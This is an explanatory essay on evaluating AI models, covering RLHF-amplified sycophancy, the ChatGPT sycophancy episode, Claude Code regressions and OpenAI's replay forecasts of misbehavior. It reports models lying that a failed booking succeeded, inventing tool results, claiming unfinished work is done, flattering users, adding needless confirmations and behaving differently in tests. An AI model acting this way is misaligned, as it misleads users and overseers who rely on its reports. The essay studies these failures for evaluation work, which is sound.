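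Training can turn a modest bias into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with a user's mistake gets one reward and every reply that corrects it gets another. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(reward gap ÷ λ)

The reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and a smaller λ means stronger training. If a model agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. A gap equal to λ multiplies those odds by 2.72, which raises agreement to 40%, and a gap of twice λ raises it to 65%. A gap equal to λ barely changes a model that almost always corrects the mistake, for example raising agreement from 0.1% to 0.3%.

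The same formula shows how a second reward can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward favors correcting by one point and the thumbs reward favors agreeing by two. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 20%, the gap in favor of agreeing is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, so training still discourages agreement. At a weight of 40%, the gap is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2, so training encourages it. With λ at 0.2, agreement that starts at 20% falls to 3% in the first case and rises to 40% in the second. OpenAI's explanation is similar, as it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs and then over-optimized against it, the same fault that Meta found in its version 12.

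Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in publicly available reward models. They used prompts in which the user was mistaken, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts but rarer on the rest, so an average over all prompts can hide the increase.

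They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes, made the same point, but neither they nor Schulman tested it.

A warning had appeared five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated user tended to react badly to hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a model grader to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant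 stopped lying and instead talked users out of the trip.

In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and treated everyone else normally. Standard sycophancy tests then showed no difference from the original model. The experiment shows how an A/B test could find that users are happier on average while a few receive dangerous advice, and how a general sycophancy test could miss the problem. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because Williams and colleagues simulated the users and designed them to be exploitable.

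Users may not notice the flattery either. Stanford (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologize, but they rated it objective just as often as others rated the less agreeable version. The problem extends well beyond OpenAI. The study, Cheng (2026), also compared how 11 models and people responded to requests for personal advice. People endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, while even the least sycophantic model did so about 77% of the time, according to the chart The Decoder reproduced.

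### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a release over a behavior problem even if the A/B test looked good. In some cases it would first offer an alpha version to users who volunteered to comment. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the first published measurements that August. On stored conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the model that replaced it, and to 0.040 for a slower reasoning model. In early live tests of the replacement, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

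The offline and live results agree, which is encouraging. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test results, some of the offline gain may come from the model learning what that grader scores well. OpenAI doesn't report how well its grader agrees with people, or how common sycophancy was to begin with. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the worry that training against obvious flattery will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant made a similar shift, though nobody has shown that GPT-5 did.

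OpenAI soon had a use for the new measure, because users found GPT-5 too formal. The company added phrases such as "Good question" to the model's replies and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the announcement.

### Three faults in Claude Code

By April 2026, Claude Code's users had been complaining for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported canceled subscriptions and users who felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and quoted an AI executive at AMD who called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline in quality to three changes.

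| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but less capable |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse at coding |

Anthropic's tests did detect the drop in quality from the first change. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Medium effort was much faster but scored slightly lower, and Anthropic judged the extra speed worth the lower score. Many users disagreed, and most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. More test cases wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the team already knew that medium effort scored lower but misjudged how much users would mind.

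The second change was meant to save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, including why it made each edit. Anthropic intended to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug caused the software to keep deleting it on every later turn. The conversation might still show that the model had left a shared function alone, but not why, and the model might then edit the function. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner.

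Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by staff did not catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

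Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reported having 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. He is one unusually heavy user, but Anthropic could have checked its logs to see how common his habit was.

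The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no regression in the chosen evaluations. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two versions of Claude, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

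### From complaints to causes

The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. In early March, Anthropic couldn't easily tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It credits the diagnosis to people who sent in sessions through the program's feedback command or posted reproducible examples.

On the forum Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, narrowed down the cause of a user's problem by reading five transcripts the user had submitted. Every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lowered default. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny therefore suspected adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason. Adaptive thinking isn't among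 the three causes in Anthropic's later account, so that account may not explain every complaint.

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The same totals appear in the post *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), an analysis that benvanik had Claude write from session logs.

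| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

These are large changes, and they describe the agent's behavior more precisely than a thumbs-down would. The dates don't align closely with Anthropic's three causes, though InfoQ concludes that the symptoms do. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The logs stop on 1 April, so they cover about a week of the deletion bug and none of the length instruction.

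In his reply to the analysis, also posted as bcherny, Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February. That fits the early decline better. The disappearance of reasoning text from the logs was central evidence in the analysis, but he explained that it was only a change in what users could see.

The work had changed too. Requests rose from about 1,500 in February to 119,000 in March, as the user went from running a few agents at a time to running ten or more on a wider range of projects. The early figures come from roughly 1,200 edits and the March ones from about 15,000. The logs are good evidence that this user's experience got worse, but they don't show how much of the decline came from Anthropic's changes and how much from harder or less closely supervised work. Rerunning the same tasks under the old and new settings would separate the two effects.

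### How many cases it takes to see a 3% drop

Anthropic doesn't say how many cases its evaluations contained, or whether "3%" means three percentage points. To see how hard such a drop is to detect, take a test that the old version passes 70% of the time and the new one 67%. The usual 5% significance level means that two equally good versions will appear to differ in one test out of 20. With 80% power, the test will detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. If each version gets its own independent cases, the number needed for each is about

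n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ (0.70 − 0.67)²

= 7.84 × 0.4311 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,750

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The size of the drop matters most, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases. If Anthropic meant 3% of the original score, so that 70% became 67.9%, the test would need about 7,600 cases per version.

| Independent cases per version | Chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67% |
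|---|---|
| 100 | 7% |
| 500 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 53% |
| 3,750 | 80% |

A team with 500 cases would therefore miss this drop about five times out of six. If both versions scored 70%, the margin of error on the difference would still be almost six points, so a result of "no regression" would not rule out a loss larger than the one Anthropic found. Teams should report that margin alongside the result.

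Running both versions on the same cases is much more efficient. Cases that both versions pass, or both fail, contribute nothing to the difference, so the noise comes only from cases where the versions disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the cases,

n ≈ 7.84 × d ÷ 0.03²

Suppose 6.5% of the cases are passed by the old version alone and 3.5% by the new version alone. Then d is 10%, and about 870 shared cases are enough. If the two results on each case were unrelated, d would be about 43% and the test would again need around 3,750 cases, although both versions could be run on the same set.

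Running each case several times averages out the model's variation from run to run. In the last example, if that variation caused all the disagreement beyond a uniform three-point fall, four runs per version would cut the number of cases needed from 870 to about 220. The total number of runs would stay the same, so repetition helps mainly when good cases are scarce. It can't make up for missing kinds of case. For example, a thousand short coding tasks won't reveal a fault that appears only after an hour's break.

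A wider set of evaluations also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference between two equally good versions. Anthropic saw the drop in one evaluation and didn't state how many it ran, though seeing it in two models makes chance less likely. Withdrawing the instruction was sensible anyway, because a line in a prompt is easy to remove and has little value if it might do harm. A team in that position can accept more false alarms. If it looks only for declines and tolerates a 10% false-alarm rate, it needs about 2,150 independent cases per version instead of the 3,750 in the original test.

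### Releasing in stages

Anthropic has since tightened its process. More of its staff will use exactly the version of Claude Code that customers have. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will also use soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable.

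In a gradual or staged rollout, the team gives the new version to a small share of users, such as 1%, and increases the share in steps. At each step, it compares these users with similar users on the old version and can go back if something looks wrong. A soak period is a minimum wait before the next step, which gives slow faults time to appear. A team that checked only the first half hour of each session would have missed the deletion bug.

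The choice of which sessions to compare also matters. Suppose a fifth of sessions go idle and the bug raises the failure rate in those from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 12%, and the team would need about 3,800 sessions per version to detect that. If it compared only idle sessions, it would need about 200 per version, which it would find among 1,000 sessions of all kinds. But someone has to think of splitting the data that way, and checking dozens of splits brings back the problem of false alarms.

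The team also needs a suitable live measure. For a coding agent, the interruptions in the log analysis look promising, because people stop an agent when they see it doing something wrong. For ChatGPT, a slower release would have exposed fewer people to the flattery, but it might not have stopped the update, because the live comparison had already favored it.

### Is formal evaluation worth its cost?

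Some developers doubt that formal tests are worth the effort, and the ChatGPT update is their best example. The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had used the model. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos's advice that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the data are measuring the wrong thing. A test covers only what its writers thought to include, and many good scores make it easier to dismiss a colleague's doubts. Thousands of test cases and a trustworthy grader are also expensive, while OpenAI's users exposed the sycophancy over a weekend for free.

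Claude Code is evidence against relying on staff to find faults instead. Anthropic's engineers use the product every day, but they were often running different builds from their customers, and they missed two serious faults. Users took weeks to get a clear diagnosis and lost working time in the process.

A hunch is also hard to act on. Lambert points out that new models often feel odd, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have been uneasy about models that turned out fine. If one candidate in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones, only 23% of their warnings will concern a bad model, so a company that blocked every release its testers warned about would hold back more than three good models for each bad one.

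Shreya Shankar is one of the best-known defenders of systematic evaluation, and her research suggests a better use for the hunch. In the EvalGen study, developers discovered many of their criteria only by looking at outputs. She and Husain also say evaluation should start with reading traces. On this view, an expert who feels something is off has started an evaluation, and the next step is to find out what is wrong and count how often it happens.

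Formal testing for a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's could have taken little effort. OpenAI's testers might have written prompts in which the user is mistaken or planning something rash, then checked how often each version went along with the user. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% with 80% power takes only about 80 independent prompts per version. The team can run the same prompts before every later release, whereas human testers have to notice the problem again each time. The effort formal testing takes depends mostly on how small a change the team needs to detect, so many teams can test for large faults even if they lack the resources to detect a 3% drop.

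Lambert also quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who advises writing the tests first and then finding a system prompt that passes them. Her advice would have helped OpenAI, which had a written rule against sycophancy but no release test for it. But Anthropic's length instruction passed its tests, so a team also needs to keep checking for problems its tests miss.

Live experiments don't automatically settle such disagreements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update to ChatGPT. In offline tests that simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1%, so unacceptable replies tripled. Live experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI released the model while promising to monitor it and investigate the discrepancy.

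The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the 9.9% figure doesn't estimate what happens in ordinary use, and OpenAI's decision may have been right. But live tests are poor at detecting changes in how a model handles rare subjects. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned self-harm, and unacceptable replies in those conversations doubled from 1% to 2%, an experiment would need about 2.3 million conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. ChatGPT has enough users for a test that large, but OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its test.

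## OpenAI's replay of real conversations before release

OpenAI forecasts how often ChatGPT will give an unacceptable reply in ordinary use by replaying ordinary conversations that people have already had with it. OpenAI's self-harm tests for GPT-5.6 couldn't show how often this would happen. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the replay method and publish its forecasts beside the rates they measured after release, so outsiders can check how well it works.

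### How a replay works

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to look up the price of a heater at three shops. The replay keeps the conversation up to that request, deletes GPT-5.2's answer and has the unreleased GPT-5.4 write its own. A model grader then checks the new answer for one kind of misbehavior, such as reporting a price that the search tool never returned. If the grader flags 200 of 100,000 replayed answers, OpenAI forecasts about the same rate for the released model. After the release, the same grader scores live answers, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

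The conversations are a random sample of recent ChatGPT use, so each kind of request appears about as often as users make it. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or encouraging people to depend on the chatbot. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as claiming to be working in the background. These nine are refined versions of categories from *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, which Williams, Raymond and Carroll posted on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025.

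### Forecasts and live rates

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
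| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging harmful dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best forecast is in the first row, where false statements about tools tripled and the replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its worst is in the last row, where it predicted a steep fall but the live rate was 21 times as high as predicted.

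OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times for the replay's forecasts, so a true rate of 10 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Over three releases, the forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast will correlate well. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the assumption that every rate would stay where it was with GPT-5.2. Both have a median error of about 1.5 times. Williams and colleagues also found no evidence in their formal test that the replay beat this assumption (p = 0.66).

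They put more weight on the 11 categories whose live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replay was closer than the old rate in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine categories. Large changes are the ones a company most needs to know about, but it can't tell before the release which categories will have them. Selecting these categories also favors the replay, because the old rate is necessarily off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them.

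Before release, a team could compare the forecasts with the previous model's live rates. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from the GPT-5.2 rate by a factor of at least 1.5. One of them, about tool results, correctly predicted a higher rate. The other seven predicted improvements, but in three of those cases the live rate rose. On this small record, a forecast of improvement deserves less trust than the median error suggests.

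Some of the replay's errors are consistent and so easier to correct. For three releases in a row, it put harassment at a little over half its live rate. A team can allow for this by also replaying the old model and comparing the two replays. Williams and colleagues did this for harmful content and correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes. OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, predicted 7 of the 13. Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the tests gave no direction. Excluding extremism, the replay predicted 9 of 10 changes correctly and the usual tests predicted 7.

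The forecasts in the table also date from after GPT-5.4's release, though the word "pre-registered" on OpenAI's page might suggest otherwise. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered the set in the table on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day, so they made the new forecasts without knowing the outcome.

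### A failure that nobody had listed

The replay can also reveal failures the old model never had, because the new model writes the answers. GPT-5.1 introduced one that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of replayed answers, which looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, would have found this before the release. But they ran the audit after the release, and GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behavior in any of the releases they studied. The result shows that the audit can find a frequent new failure, but it is only weak evidence that the audit can find a rare one.

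For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 live conversations found no new kind of misaligned behavior. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit notices every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and the only evidence they offer for that is the case of calculator hacking.

The 20 categories don't include sycophancy, which OpenAI's release tests also didn't cover in April 2025. The closest categories are encouraging dependence and reinforcing delusional beliefs. A grader built to detect invented search results will pass a flattering answer, so the replay would catch a repeat of GPT-4o's sycophancy only if it turned up in the audit or someone added a grader for it.

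A good forecast also doesn't prove that a grader is accurate. As at DoorDash, the same grader produces both the forecast and the live rate, and will miss the same kinds of failure in both. False alarms matter more for rare behavior. In live traffic, the graders flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 as unsafe on self-harm, and a grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 27,000 would produce that rate even if GPT-5.4 never failed. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier releases, but the paper doesn't give their error rates.

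### Do models recognize the tests?

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does with users. OpenAI reports that this has influenced the results of some alignment tests. To compare replays with hand-written tests, Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about oversight.

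| | Live use | Replays | Scheming tests | Reward hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its instructions or its developers. Reward hacking tests check whether it exploits flaws in a task instead of doing the work.

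As expected, replays resemble live use, because everything before the last reply is a real conversation. The gap between replays and hand-written tests is very large, but the 26.8% comes almost entirely from one set of tests about sabotaging safety evaluations. In most of the other scheming tests, the model's reasoning rarely or never mentioned an alignment test. The separate copy often relied on obvious clues in the format, such as an exam-style question, and recognizing an exam question doesn't necessarily change the answer.

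*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar live situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave well only when they suspect a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. An artificial task can therefore give a misleading result because the model misunderstands its purpose, which is a good reason to use real requests where possible.

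### No failures in 10,000 replies

Suppose a team replays 10,000 random conversations and finds no dangerous replies. If the true failure rate is p and the replies are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, but at that rate a chatbot that writes a million replies a day would still produce 300 dangerous ones. For other sample sizes, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of replies sampled. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3.75 in 10,000.

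The same rule gives the sample size needed to find a rare failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies, a team would have to replay 30 million. With one million, the chance is about 10%. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterward. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm and the model fails in 1% of those, or one in 100,000 overall. A random replay would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of catching one failure, while a replay of only self-harm conversations would need about 300. The team can then weight the result by that group's share of all conversations. The method still misses failures in conversations that nobody identified as risky.

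Other tests are designed to find the worst cases rather than estimate rates. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) describes an auditing tool that steers simulated conversations toward a chosen behavior. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior, it outperformed an auditor that relies on random sampling. OpenAI has also built difficult tests from failures it observed in a model it was using internally, and reports that improving on those tests led to safer behavior in live use.

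### What a stored conversation leaves out

In a replay, the new model writes one reply and the conversation ends. If the reply flatters a user who is planning something rash, the replay doesn't show whether the user goes further or what the model says next. The earlier replies also came from the old model, and the new one may imitate them. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but those experiments were preliminary. Simulated customers like DoorDash's can react to the model's replies, though not always as people would.

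People may also ask a new model for different things. To separate this problem from faults in the simulation, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had later had with GPT-5.4 itself. With the conversations matched, any remaining difference from the live rates had to come from faults in the simulation. These faults caused the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between its software for generating replies and ChatGPT's. But people used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in fairly similar ways, and a major new feature could change what they ask for much more.

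Tools are harder to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and the files and services it used have often changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tool results, and tried this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the level of guessing, when the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

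The judge and the tool simulator were both GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same flaws. The replays of GPT-5.4's own sessions are more convincing evidence, because they gave misbehavior rates close to the real ones. The replays also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but OpenAI's account doesn't compare that prediction with what happened later.

### Whose conversations, and who may use them

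OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details, and it publishes only overall rates. The study left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to them. They also may not apply to people who opt out because they discuss sensitive matters. Automatic removal doesn't fully protect privacy, since a rare illness and a small employer can together identify someone even without a name.

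For the same reasons, companies rarely give outsiders such data. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, lists what OpenAI provided so it could test GPT-5.6 Sol: access to the model and its raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December 2026, in which the nonprofit's staff will work inside the company and see raw reasoning and transcripts from past training and test runs. Neither list includes users' conversations.

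Outsiders can instead use WildChat, the public collection from which Potts and Sudhof took their ChatGPT conversations. Its users got free access to the chatbot in return for sharing what they wrote. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes the words "my data may be published or shared" from the consent notice, but warns that even public material can harm people if the wrong audience sees it. WildChat also has unusually many heavy users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found such large spikes of activity in a later, bigger version that its main analysis drops everything from September 2024 onward.

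Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models to forecast how often the models would misbehave in live use. Although the conversations were two to three years old, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the live rate on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

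An outsider can also run the same conversations through models from several companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models, using an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.97). This may be because ordinary conversations reveal something about high-stakes behavior or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, but the researchers don't know which.

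WildChat is least useful for evaluating agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Forecast errors for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, including false claims about tools and unfinished tasks, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. OpenAI still lists replays among its methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, but outsiders have no comparable public collection of agent sessions to replay.
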